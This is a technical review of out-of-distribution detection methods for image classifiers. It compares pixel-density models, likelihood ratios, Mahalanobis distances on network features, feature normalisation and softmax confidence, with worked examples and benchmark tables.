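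Zhang and colleagues trained PixelCNN++ models, which predict an image pixel by pixel, on FashionMNIST. After ordinary training, the models had an AUROC of 9.7% against MNIST. When the researchers trained the same architecture to lower the density of MNIST images as well, the AUROC was 100%, and the average log-likelihood of familiar images fell only from −1550 to −1562. The architecture can therefore represent a density that fits familiar images well and detects these digits. But the second kind of training used MNIST images, so the experiment doesn't show that the resulting models would detect other unfamiliar inputs.

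### Simple images and newer models

Newer density models have similar failures. Li and colleagues tested a Diffusion Transformer trained on ImageNet. This type of network learns to remove noise from images, and they scored each image by the model's denoising error, which approximates a bound on its log-likelihood. The scores worked reasonably well for detecting photographs of plants and animals from iNaturalist as unfamiliar but failed badly on textures, because the model could often reconstruct noisy textures accurately even though it had never trained on them.

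Lu and colleagues ranked the CIFAR-10 test images by density under several models, including Glow, PixelCNN++, a diffusion model and iGPT, a transformer that predicts pixels in sequence. The images with the highest density were smooth and plain, while those with the lowest were busy and textured. Images that JPEG compresses well also tended to rank higher. The rank correlation between density and JPEG compressibility, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for the diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT.

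They then retrained three of the models on only the 10% of training images with the lowest density, and again on only the single lowest-density image. The table gives the rank correlation between each model's original and new rankings of the test images, at two points in training.

| Model | Untrained | Lowest 10% of images | One image |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT | 0.03 | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.96, 0.94 |
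| PixelCNN++ | 0.02 | 0.91, 0.98 | 0.13, 0.13 |
| Glow | 0.48 | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.89, 0.84 |

After training on one complex image, iGPT and Glow still gave simple images the highest density. This is strong evidence that the density they compute depends more on the architecture and training method than on the training data, which supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models are wrong. PixelCNN++ is an exception, because after training on one image it ranked images mostly by their superficial resemblance to that image. The correlations measured before training suggest that Glow's tendency to give simple images high density is partly built in, while the other two models acquire it in training.

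Even a perfect density model could rank inputs unhelpfully. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, a typical dog breed is a hundredth as probable as a typical cat breed, so a model that captures breeds accurately will assign dogs lower density than cats. This difference is irrelevant to detecting other animals, and it would disappear if the model recorded only "dog" or "cat". One reason to measure density on a network's features instead of on pixels is that features can leave out such irrelevant details.

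### Comparing with a background density

Likelihood-ratio methods use a second density, r(x), to represent inputs in general, and flag an input if p(x) / r(x) is low. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* explains why this helps. Averaged over incoming data Q, the log-ratio is

E[log p(x) − log r(x)] = KL(Q‖R) − KL(Q‖P)

The entropy of the incoming data appears in both log-densities, so it cancels in the ratio. The determinant cancels too, so the ratio is the same in all coordinates.

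Zhang and Wischik list several ways to obtain the background density, including a model trained on familiar images with randomly changed pixels, a model trained on a large general collection of images, and an ordinary compression program. A compression program works because a file length of L bits corresponds to a probability of 2^(−L). Simple images compress to short files, which correspond to high probabilities, so dividing by this probability compensates for their simplicity.

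If the background is the true distribution of the unfamiliar inputs, the ratio gives the best possible AUROC, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result on choosing between two hypotheses. Users rarely know that distribution, though, and a wrong guess may not help at all. In the plane example, suppose the background is a Gaussian with the same centre. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the ratio is lowest at the centre and the AUROC is 99%, but with a standard deviation of 10, the ratio is highest at the centre, as the density is, and the AUROC is still 1%. However, the narrower background makes the detector accept inputs arbitrarily far from the centre. Zhang and colleagues prove that every score fails against some unfamiliar distribution.

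Kim and Yoon's remedy adds noise to each image before Glow computes its plain density. They use a separate pretrained network to measure how similar the image's features are to those of the familiar images, and add more noise when the similarity is lower. This restored the expected order on ten pairs of datasets. It worked about as well when they discarded the image and gave Glow only the noise, which they take as evidence that entropy, rather than content, governs the density. But in that version, all information about the image comes from the similarity, and Glow only converts the noise strength into a score, so the good results are evidence for the pretrained features more than for density over pixels.

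Zhang and Wischik show that even an entropy-based detector is a likelihood-ratio test. Its background density is proportional to

p(x) exp(H(x))

where H(x) is the predictive entropy. Dividing this by p(x) leaves exp(H(x)), which ranks inputs in the same order as the entropy itself. Using predictive entropy therefore amounts to assuming that unfamiliar inputs occur in the same places as familiar ones, but more often where the label is ambiguous. Plain density corresponds to a constant background, which assumes that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere. House numbers fit neither assumption well, since they occupy a small part of the space of possible images and nothing ties them to the boundaries between animals and vehicles.

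## What goes wrong when density is measured on a network's internal features?

A density over pixels depends heavily on details such as smoothness, which have little to do with what an image shows. Distances between raw images are not very meaningful either, as van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) note in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*. Moving a cat two pixels to the left can change thousands of pixel values, even though the image still shows the same cat. A trained classifier already converts images into features in which members of a class lie close together. Many researchers therefore measure density or distance on those features, which also saves them from training a second model.

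The move to features helps only if the features contain what distinguishes unfamiliar inputs, and not too much else. Training a classifier guarantees neither.

### Fitting one Gaussian per class

The fit begins once the classifier is trained. One runs all N training images through the network, records their features z, and averages them within each class to get the class means μᵢ. One then subtracts from every feature vector the mean of its own class and combines the remainders into a matrix:

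S = (1/N) Σ (z − μ)(z − μ)ᵀ

The sum runs over all training images, and μ is the mean of each image's class. The diagonal entries of S are the variances of each feature within classes, and the other entries are the covariances between pairs of features. The detector uses only the class means and S to compute the Mahalanobis distance of a new input.

Mukhoti and colleagues give each class its own matrix Sᵢ instead. Their density is the sum of the class densities, weighted by the share πᵢ of training images in each class:

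q(z) = Σᵢ πᵢ N(z; μᵢ, Sᵢ)

Estimating a separate covariance matrix for each class takes much more data than estimating one shared matrix S. With 2,048 features, as in a ResNet-50, each matrix has about 2.1 million distinct entries. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 training images per class, fewer than the number of features, so the matrix for a single class has no inverse and the distance is undefined. Sharing S across all classes avoids this because it is estimated from all 1.3 million images.

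Even when the inverse exists, it can be inaccurate. Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, fitted a Gaussian to 5,000 simulated points in 2,000 dimensions. The training points in such a fit have an average squared distance of 2,000, but new points from the same distribution average about 3,300. They concluded that the detector would fail on unfamiliar inputs less than about 62 units from the mean. With 20,000 training points, this limit fell to 50.

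### When familiar and unfamiliar inputs have the same features

In feature overlap, which some papers call feature collapse, a network maps familiar and unfamiliar inputs to the same place in feature space. This can happen because a classifier only needs to keep information that helps separate its classes.

In the earlier example with two Gaussian classes centred on (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the exact log-odds are 4x₁, so a network could output perfect class probabilities with the horizontal coordinate x₁ as its only feature. All inputs on a vertical line would then have the same feature value, however far they were from the data. The table compares the detectors, each set to a 5% false-alarm rate.

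| Input | Density on the plane | Density of the feature x₁ | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 0) | flags | flags | accepts |
| (0, 0) | accepts | accepts | flags |
| (0, 6) | flags | accepts | flags |
| (2, 6) | flags | accepts | accepts |

The density-based detector now misses the last two inputs, which it would have caught on the plane. Nothing flags (2, 6) any more.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues observed something similar when they trained an ordinary network on two Gaussian classes on a plane. The network squeezed the plane almost into a line and mapped a point far from the training data onto one of the classes.

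Li and colleagues demonstrated the problem by training a ResNet-18 on photographs from three CIFAR-10 classes (airplanes, cats and trucks) and using dogs as unfamiliar inputs. The network classified about 95% of familiar images correctly, but the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%, barely better than chance. In a plot of the two directions in which the features varied most, the dogs overlapped almost entirely with the cats. Fur, ears and four legs are enough to tell a cat from an airplane or a truck, so training didn't require the network to learn how cats differ from dogs.

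Classification accuracy doesn't reveal overlap. *Latent Discriminant deterministic Uncertainty* (2022) illustrates this with two small networks trained on the Two Moons dataset. They performed equally well, although the features of one had collapsed.

### Why entropy cannot recover the lost information

Entropy-based detectors start from the same features, z. If a dog and a cat have the same z, they have the same logits, probabilities and entropy. Every score computed from the probabilities is a function of z, so it cannot have a higher AUROC than the best possible score computed from z.

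The final layer usually discards further information. A ResNet-18 has 512 features, but with three classes the softmax output depends only on two differences between logits, so changing the features in any of the remaining 510 directions doesn't affect the entropy. An unfamiliar input can therefore have unusual features and ordinary class probabilities, but not the reverse.

Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, measured how useful some of this neglected information is. They removed each feature vector's component along the predicted class's weight vector, then compared the direction of the remainder with the average direction for that class in training. On three ImageNet networks, the resulting score had an AUROC 2.3 to 4.2 percentage points higher than the energy score, which uses only the logits. On two CIFAR-100 networks, it was 0.9 to 5.0 points lower.

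The low AUROC for dogs does not by itself prove that their features are indistinguishable from those of cats, because the Mahalanobis distance is only one possible score and can fail even when the features contain the information needed to tell the two apart.

### Directions that drown out the difference

To see how much each direction contributes, one can rewrite the squared Mahalanobis distance using the eigenvectors of S, a set of perpendicular directions in which the features vary independently of each other in the fitted Gaussian:

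(z − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − μ) = Σ l²/λ

Here l is the input's offset from the class mean in one direction, λ is the variance in that direction, and the sum runs over all directions. Dividing by λ makes every direction contribute 1 on average for familiar inputs. A direction unrelated to unfamiliarity therefore counts as much as one that reveals it.

Suppose familiar features follow a standard Gaussian, and unfamiliar ones differ only by a shift of four standard deviations in one direction. Distance from the familiar mean along that direction alone separates the two with an AUROC of 99.5%. Adding 99 irrelevant directions lowers the AUROC to about 77%, and adding 999 lowers it to about 60%. The shift still adds 16 to the squared distance on average, but random variation across 1,000 directions gives the squared distance a standard deviation of about 45.

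This effect probably matters more than estimation error in one of Maciejewski and colleagues' simulations, which shifts unfamiliar points by eight standard deviations in 2,000 dimensions. Estimating S from 5,000 points gives an AUROC of about 71% by the same kind of calculation, but even the exact S gives only about 76%. Someone who knew the direction of the shift could separate familiar from unfamiliar points almost perfectly.

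*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) reports results for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data. Unfamiliar images were clearly further from the class means than familiar ones in the 120 directions with the largest variance, but about equally far in the other directions. Those other directions made up a large part of the total distance, which detected unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only 75%.

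### What a detector could achieve with unfamiliar examples

Li and colleagues tried to separate the two problems by giving detectors information they would not normally have. They used four ImageNet networks (two ResNets and two vision transformers) and three unfamiliar datasets: textures, iNaturalist images of plants and animals, and ImageNet-OOD, which contains new classes from the larger version of ImageNet.

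First, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on both familiar and unfamiliar features and tested it on held-out examples. They attribute any shortfall from an AUROC of 100% to indistinguishable features. Even the oracle could not clearly separate familiar from unfamiliar images on the harder datasets.

The oracle's error is best read as an estimate of how much familiar and unfamiliar features overlap. Li and colleagues call it irreducible for any feature-based method, which is too strong because the oracle is a linear classifier and can miss differences that a distance detects. For example, if familiar and unfamiliar features in one dimension have the same mean but the unfamiliar ones spread ten times as widely, a linear classifier does no better than chance, while distance from the mean has an AUROC of 94%.

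The second experiment applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, to the familiar and unfamiliar features together. It then computed the Mahalanobis distance using only the top 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions and kept whichever number gave the highest AUROC. This improved the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly the whole gap between the ordinary Mahalanobis distance and the linear oracle. Their features contained most of the information needed to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, but the ordinary distance gave it too little weight.

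Which directions were useful depended on the unfamiliar data. For the smaller vision transformer, the 32 directions chosen using ImageNet-OOD improved detection of ImageNet-OOD but considerably worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist images. A user who doesn't know what unfamiliar inputs to expect therefore can't choose directions this way.

Larger networks reduce the overlap, but slowly. Li and colleagues compared twelve networks, the largest of which was a ViT-G/14 pretrained with DINOv2 on an internet-scale collection of images. Even with that network's features, the oracle had an error of more than 5% on ImageNet-OOD. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the oracle for every network, and choosing the directions with the help of unfamiliar images again closed much of the gap.

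### Why a worse fit can detect better

Li and colleagues also changed the matrix S directly. They started with the S of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and moved it gradually towards the identity matrix, which treats all features as uncorrelated and equally variable. The Gaussians fitted the familiar features less and less well, but the AUROC for ImageNet-OOD rose at every step.

With so many training images, estimation error in S is an unlikely explanation. More likely, replacing S with the identity matrix helps because it gives more weight to directions with high variance. The Mahalanobis distance then becomes the ordinary distance, and each direction contributes l² instead of l²/λ. In the example with 1,000 directions, suppose the informative direction has ten times the standard deviation of the others, and the shift is still four of its own standard deviations. The Mahalanobis distance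 still has an AUROC of 60%, but the ordinary distance has an AUROC above 99%.

If the informative direction varied only a tenth as much as the others, though, the ordinary distance would be no better than chance. The haystack problem was an extreme case because its only informative feature did not vary in the training data. Maciejewski and colleagues likewise found that no version of the distance was best on all their image benchmarks, and that the ordinary distance sometimes beat the Mahalanobis distance.

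### Forcing the network to keep inputs apart

One way to prevent overlap is to restrict how much the network may shrink or stretch distances. For any two inputs x and x′ with features f(x) and f(x′), the two-sided constraint is

a · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ b · d(x, x′)

where d is a distance and a and b are positive constants. The lower bound prevents different inputs from having the same features. The upper bound prevents small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features, which would make the classifier generalise badly.

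Mukhoti and colleagues encourage this behaviour with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the layer computes x + g(x) instead of g(x). Spectral normalisation scales down the weights in g so that they can't stretch any distance by more than a chosen factor. If g as a whole stretches distances by at most c, then

(1 − c) d(x, x′) ≤ d(x + g(x), x′ + g(x′)) ≤ (1 + c) d(x, x′)

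The inequality guarantees a positive lower bound only if c is less than 1, and the guarantee weakens with depth. With c = 0.5, ten layers could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. Mukhoti and colleagues set the limit for each layer's weights to 3 in their Dirty-MNIST experiments, so the inequality doesn't guarantee any separation there.

A strict lower bound is also impossible for a network with fewer features than input values. CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values, while the wide residual network in these experiments has 640 features. No continuous function can map every point in 3,072 dimensions to a different point in 640 dimensions, so some images must share their features. The method can at most reduce overlap among the images that occur in practice.

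Mukhoti and colleagues changed other parts of the network for the same reason. Some residual connections in a standard ResNet shrink the image by keeping only one pixel in every block of four, so they replaced this step with an average over the block. They also replaced ReLU units with units that multiply negative numbers by 0.01.

The test of the constraint compared a wide residual network with VGG-16, an older design without residual connections. The table gives AUROC values with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data.

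| Network | Score | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | Entropy | 94.4% | 89.4% | 88.4% |
| Wide ResNet | Feature density | 96.1% | 90.9% | 90.6% |
| Wide ResNet, spectral normalisation | Feature density | 97.9% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| VGG-16 | Entropy | 85.8% | 82.5% | 83.1% |
| VGG-16 | Feature density | 89.3% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| VGG-16, spectral normalisation | Feature density | 89.6% | 86.4% | 86.6% |

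Spectral normalisation made little difference, especially in VGG-16. Mukhoti and colleagues infer that residual connections matter more. But VGG-16 is also less accurate than the wide residual network, and its entropy scores are 5 to 9 percentage points lower, compared with 4 to 7 points for its density scores. The comparison doesn't show that a lack of residual connections harms density scores more than entropy scores.

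The results on Dirty-MNIST, where the unfamiliar inputs were images of clothing, are better evidence. Feature density had an AUROC of 99.9% in a ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation, but only 89.0% in VGG-16 and 71.4% in LeNet, although entropy did about equally well in all three. On Two Moons, feature density also gave sensible results in a network with residual connections and spectral normalisation, but not in one with neither.

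Van Amersfoort and colleagues report an even larger difference for a method that places a Gaussian process on top of the features. When trained on CIFAR-10 with a network similar to VGG-16, the method classified 93.6% of images correctly but detected house numbers with an AUROC of 49.8%. The AUROC was 95.9% with a constrained wide residual network. Part of the difference is specific to this method, because its training objective directly rewards mapping inputs close together.

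Other studies are less encouraging. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) found that two-sided constraints reduce overlap, mostly because of the residual connections. The constraints improved detection on simple tasks but not significantly on more complex ones. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (2024) also found that spectral normalisation made little difference to its own detector on a ResNet-18.

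The constraint depends on a distance between inputs, and *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) notes that such a distance is hard to choose for high-dimensional data. Problems with pixel distance were the reason for moving to features. A dog photograph may be no further in pixels from a given cat photograph than another cat photograph is. The constraint then keeps the dog's features from coinciding with those of any particular cat, but it keeps the cats apart just as much, so the dog's features can still fall among the cats' features.

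Preserving every difference between images reduces the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in a network's features, but it can also add irrelevant directions to the feature space.

### Subtracting a background distance

Ren and colleagues address irrelevant directions with the relative Mahalanobis distance. They fit one more Gaussian to all training features together, ignoring the labels, and subtract the squared distance to it:

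R(x) = minᵢ Mᵢ(x) − M₀(x)

Here Mᵢ is the squared distance to class i, and M₀ is the squared distance to the overall mean, scaled by the overall scatter. This is a likelihood ratio like those for pixel densities, with the overall Gaussian as the background.

The two contributions cancel in a direction where all classes have the same mean, because the overall Gaussian is the same as the class Gaussians there, but they don't cancel in a direction that separates the classes. Suppose two classes have means of 3 and −3 in some direction and a variance of 1, which makes the overall variance 10. A familiar input at 3 contributes 0 − 0.9 = −0.9, while an unfamiliar input at 0 contributes 9 − 0 = 9.

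In a simulation where unfamiliar inputs differed from familiar ones in only one direction, the subtraction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100%. The gains on real data were smaller. The table shows AUROC values for networks that Ren and colleagues trained from scratch. The genomics benchmark consists of DNA sequences.

| Familiar and unfamiliar data | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
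| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | 74.9% | 81.0% | 80.1% |
| CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 88.5% | 89.7% | 89.3% |
| Genomics | 53.1% | 69.0% | 66.5% |

On the genomics data, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance's AUROC fell from 66% to 53% as the classifier's test accuracy rose from 82% to 86%. The relative distance improved as accuracy rose.

The advantage was also large for pretrained networks that Ren and colleagues did not train further. When they fine-tuned the networks on the familiar classes, the advantage usually shrank or disappeared. With a fine-tuned vision transformer on CIFAR-100, the relative distance did slightly worse than the ordinary distance (93.1% against 94.4%). Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning had already removed most of the irrelevant features. Li and colleagues found that the relative distance helped ResNets detect ImageNet-OOD but made little difference or hurt detection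 for vision transformers. Choosing directions using unfamiliar images worked better for every network.

The subtraction is justified only if directions that don't separate the familiar classes are also irrelevant to detection. Suppose all classes have the same mean and variance in some direction, and an unfamiliar input lies ten standard deviations out in that direction. This adds 100 to the ordinary squared distance but nothing to the relative one. The relative distance therefore suits near-OOD inputs better than far-OOD inputs, because near-OOD inputs tend to differ from the training data in the same ways that the familiar classes differ from each other.

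Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet networks on five unfamiliar datasets in *Mahalanobis++*, and their results fit this account. On NINCO, a near-OOD dataset that its creators checked for familiar objects, the average miss rate (FPR95) was 4.6 percentage points lower with the relative distance than with the ordinary distance. Averaged over all five datasets, three of which are far-OOD, the difference was only 0.7 points.

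### Normalising the features

Müller and Hein's own remedy concerns the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class followed a Gaussian, their lengths would vary little, just as samples from the 100-dimensional Gaussian above all lie at about the same distance from its centre. In SwinV2-B, a vision transformer with 1,024 features, lengths varied far more than they would under the fitted Gaussians, both within and between classes.

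A shared S is misleading when some classes' features vary much more than others'. Suppose class A has features of length 10, with a standard deviation of 1 in some direction perpendicular to both class means, while the equally common class B has features of length 100, with a standard deviation of 10 in that direction. The shared variance in that direction is (1 + 100)/2, or about 50. An unfamiliar input displaced by 10 from A's mean in that direction is ten of A's standard deviations away, but its squared distance under S is only about 2.

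Dividing every feature vector by its length, as Sun and colleagues do for nearest neighbours, removes the mismatch. Both classes then scatter by about 0.1, and the unfamiliar input is displaced by 0.71. That displacement alone adds about 50 to the squared distance. Müller and Hein normalize the features this way before computing the means and S, and do the same to every new input.

Without feature normalisation, short feature vectors from SwinV2-B had small Mahalanobis distances whether or not the images were familiar, so the detector accepted many unfamiliar images. The same effect explains some failures on plain black or single-colour images, which produce little activity in the network and therefore short feature vectors. On 17 sets of simple synthetic images, the ordinary Mahalanobis detector missed at least 10% of the images in 5 of the sets with one network, 10 with another and 14 with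 a third. With normalised features, it missed fewer than 10% in every set.

Over all 44 networks and five datasets, normalising the features reduced the ordinary distance's average miss rate from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for MSP. For SwinV2-B, the rate fell from 41.6% to 26.7%. Normalisation made detection worse on three networks, including two vision transformers whose training had already produced features of fairly constant length. It also lowered the relative distance's average miss rate, from 41.8% to 38.9%, but this was still higher than the ordinary distance's rate with normalised features.

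Yang and colleagues confirmed the benefit on five networks. Normalisation raised the average AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 74.5% to 83.6%, with gains on individual networks ranging from 1.4 to 18.9 percentage points. For the three ImageNet networks, they fitted the Gaussians to only about 1% of the training images, which may have put the distance without normalisation at a disadvantage.

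Normalisation works on features that the network has already computed, so it can't restore information that the network discarded. Near-OOD images remain difficult even with normalised features. On SSB-hard, a dataset of classes that closely resemble those in ImageNet, the three networks for which Müller and Hein give detailed results still missed 47% to 63% of the unfamiliar images.

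## Do the failures seen in toy problems also appear in real networks?

The failures seen in toy problems also appear in real networks, but usually in a milder form. With real images, as in two-dimensional toy problems, either kind of detector can work better, depending on the unfamiliar inputs. It also depends on the network and its training, which two-dimensional plots don't show.

### Sixteen pairs of image datasets

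Tajwar and colleagues, who built the toy datasets, also ran experiments on images in 2021. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and paired these training sets with seven unfamiliar datasets. After they removed pairs with many classes in common, 16 remained. They gave the detectors no unfamiliar images in advance.

The Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than MSP on 14 of the 16 pairs, but on only 7 when the experiment was repeated with a tenth of the training data. The table lists AUROC values for six of the pairs.

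| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | MSP, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | MSP, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 89.7% | 77.8% | 72.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 95.0% | 95.1% | 60.5% | 89.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 74.3% | 76.0% | 75.4% | 65.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 75.3% | 61.0% | 55.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 80.7% | 88.1% | 55.8% | 82.3% |
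| CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | 81.2% | 83.7% | 65.0% | 52.0% |

With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data, the Mahalanobis distance is better at detecting house numbers and MSP is better at detecting CIFAR-10. This fits the toy problems, since house numbers look nothing like CIFAR-100, while CIFAR-10 shows similar animals and vehicles that could fall between the familiar classes. But similarity alone doesn't predict which detector is better. When the two CIFAR datasets are swapped, the familiar and unfamiliar images are just as similar, yet the Mahalanobis distance is better.

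The differences are also much smaller than in the toy problems, where MSP had an AUROC of 0% on one dataset and 100% on the other. With all the training data, the largest gap between the two detectors is 7.4 percentage points, and MSP's AUROC never falls below 74%.

Tajwar and colleagues attribute the poor results with less data to the difficulty of estimating the covariance matrix S. This is probably only part of the reason. A ResNet-34 has 512 features, and a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images. If the features were Gaussian, estimating S from those images would make the squared distances of new familiar images only about 11% too large on average. The networks' accuracy on CIFAR-100 also fell from 79% to 37%, so their features probably contained less of the information that a detector needs.

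Tuning can matter more than the choice of detector. ODIN, introduced by Liang, Li and Srikant, adds a temperature and a small input change to MSP. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and SVHN as the unfamiliar data, its AUROC rose from 81.2% to 96.2% when Tajwar and colleagues chose its settings using unfamiliar images. The same kind of tuning raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 88.1% to 94.3%, so ODIN did worse than the Mahalanobis distance before tuning and better after it.

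### Why pictures of a plane can mislead

Pearce and colleagues argue that such pictures make softmax confidence look less reliable than it is. They define the region of feature space where each detector succeeds as the points it scores as more uncertain than, say, 95% of the training data. The softmax region lies near the decision boundaries and is smaller than the density region, but training tends to enlarge it and move unfamiliar inputs into it.

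Training enlarges the region by rearranging the decision boundaries. In the ideal arrangement, all K weight vectors have the same length and point as far away from each other as possible, so the cosine of the angle between any two is −1/(K − 1). This angle is 120° for three classes and about 96° for ten. Each class forms a tight cluster in the direction of its own weight vector. Pearce and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that this arrangement minimises the usual training loss with a penalty on large weights. The final layers of real networks came close to it, except that related classes, such as dog breeds, had more similar weight vectors.

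One experiment tested whether the arrangement of the final-layer weights matters by fixing them in different arrangements in a small network and training the rest of the network on three classes of handwritten digits. Every version classified about 99.5% of digits correctly, but only the ideal arrangement and the one the network learned by itself had a high AUROC for detecting clothing. Two classifiers with equal accuracy can therefore differ greatly as detectors.

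Unfamiliar inputs tend to land in the softmax region because the network acts as a filter. Its layers respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes, and most unfamiliar images lack these patterns or contain them in unusual combinations. The effect on the logits follows from

wᵢ · z = ‖wᵢ‖ ‖z‖ cos θᵢ

where θᵢ is the angle between the features z and the weight vector of class i. Weak patterns make z shorter, which lowers confidence just as a higher temperature does. Unusual combinations make z point less clearly towards any one class.

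Pearce and colleagues combine the two effects in a rough formula. If the weight vectors have length one and the ideal arrangement, and c is the largest of the cosines, then

MSP ≈ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) exp[−‖z‖ (1/(K − 1) + c)])

The formula approximates each of the other cosines as −1/(K − 1). For ten classes, it gives the following values.

| Length of z | Largest cosine c | MSP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 99.96% |
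| 10 | 0.5 | 98.0% |
| 5 | 0.9 | 94.6% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 70.2% |

If the first row represents a typical familiar image, the network is much less confident about an unfamiliar image whose features are half as long and less well aligned.

In a two-dimensional toy problem, the network has nothing to filter out because its features are simple functions of the two coordinates. The easiest way to create an unfamiliar input there is to move a familiar one outwards, which lengthens its feature vector and raises confidence. The image equivalent of the new class at (8, 0) in the Gaussian example would be a familiar photograph with every pixel value multiplied by four, and most such images would be invalid. Pearce and colleagues doubt that a digit with brighter pixels should count as unfamiliar.

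They also tested the filter on random inputs. They shrank handwritten digits to 9 × 9 black or white pixels, trained a network on them, and gave it 2²⁷ (about 134 million) random patterns out of the 2⁸¹ possible ones. The patterns with the highest confidence were noisy but recognisably similar to digits. This shows that high confidence is not spread arbitrarily over the input space. The test is weaker evidence about rare failures, because a random sample almost never contains an organised image of something else. Hein and colleagues used a search to find confident noise images that random sampling would have missed.

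Softmax confidence usually beats chance because of this filter, but the filter can't reject an unfamiliar image that contains the patterns it responds to. For example, Li and colleagues' network confidently classified some dogs as trucks.

### How much each cause contributes

Pearce and colleagues also examined why softmax confidence sometimes fails. They trained ResNet-18 networks on each of five datasets, used the other four as unfamiliar data, and compared the AUROC of three scores computed from the same network.

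They first computed predictive entropy, then divided all logits by ten and computed it again. The division corrects for saturation, where so many top probabilities round to exactly 1 that the detector can't rank the inputs. Next, they replaced entropy with feature density, estimated by a mixture of Gaussians. They attributed the resulting improvement jointly to two problems with entropy: the network extrapolates confidently to unfamiliar inputs, and ambiguous familiar inputs raise the threshold. They attributed the remaining gap between density's AUROC and 100% to feature overlap.

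| Familiar data | Entropy | Feature density | Lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Lost to feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

The last two columns are in percentage points. Saturation caused no loss, although the caption of the published table calls it the dominant cause. That table also gives 0.7 for feature overlap on CIFAR-10, but the value must be 10.7 to match the density score of 89.3% and the mean of 7.4.

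On average, feature overlap lowers AUROC more than extrapolation and ambiguity combined, but the balance differs sharply between datasets. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, the two simplest, overlap has little effect and density fixes most of the problem. On CIFAR-100, density improves AUROC by only 2 points, and a gap of 17.5 points remains.

The subtraction assumes that the fitted density is accurate. Pearce and colleagues put considerable effort into tuning it, but a Gaussian mixture can fail even when the features contain the information needed, for instance because irrelevant directions outweigh the useful ones. Every such failure counts as overlap. A better density estimate might therefore shift some of the 7.4 points from overlap to the other cause, and a shift of 1.6 points would make the two equal.

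The method also assumes that density detects nearly everything that entropy detects. Suppose switching from entropy to density gains 6 points on confident unfamiliar inputs but loses 2 points on inputs between the training clusters. The subtraction then attributes only 4 points to extrapolation and ambiguity, and it attributes the 2 lost points to feature overlap even though the features did not overlap. The estimates are therefore stronger evidence that extrapolation is not the whole problem than they are for the exact split.

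Pearce and colleagues repeated the measurement with an EfficientNet-B1 pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on five other datasets: satellite images, cancer images, pets, flowers and bean plants. Entropy had a mean AUROC of 99.5%, and density had 100.0%. They conclude that pretraining largely removes feature overlap. However, the datasets changed along with the network, and satellite images are easy to tell from pets. Larger pretrained networks did much worse on the near-OOD tests in the previous section, so pretraining has not solved the problem in general.

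### Newer benchmarks

More recent comparisons include transformers and larger images. Yang and colleagues tested 16 existing detectors on five networks, with eight unfamiliar datasets for each. The table gives their average AUROC for MSP, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance, and the Mahalanobis distance on features rescaled to length one. The familiar data is CIFAR-100 for the first two networks and ImageNet for the other three.

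| Network | Near-OOD: MSP | Near-OOD: Mahalanobis | Near-OOD: rescaled | Far-OOD: MSP | Far-OOD: Mahalanobis | Far-OOD: rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 79.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 77.9% | 68.9% | 83.8% |
| WideResNet-40-2 | 76.7% | 71.6% | 76.5% | 73.6% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.3% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 82.0% | 63.2% | 85.7% |
| ViT-B (transformer) | 74.3% | 69.2% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 79.4% | 86.3% |
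| Swin-B (transformer) | 81.1% | 81.0% | 85.4% | 87.4% | 90.2% | 90.0% |

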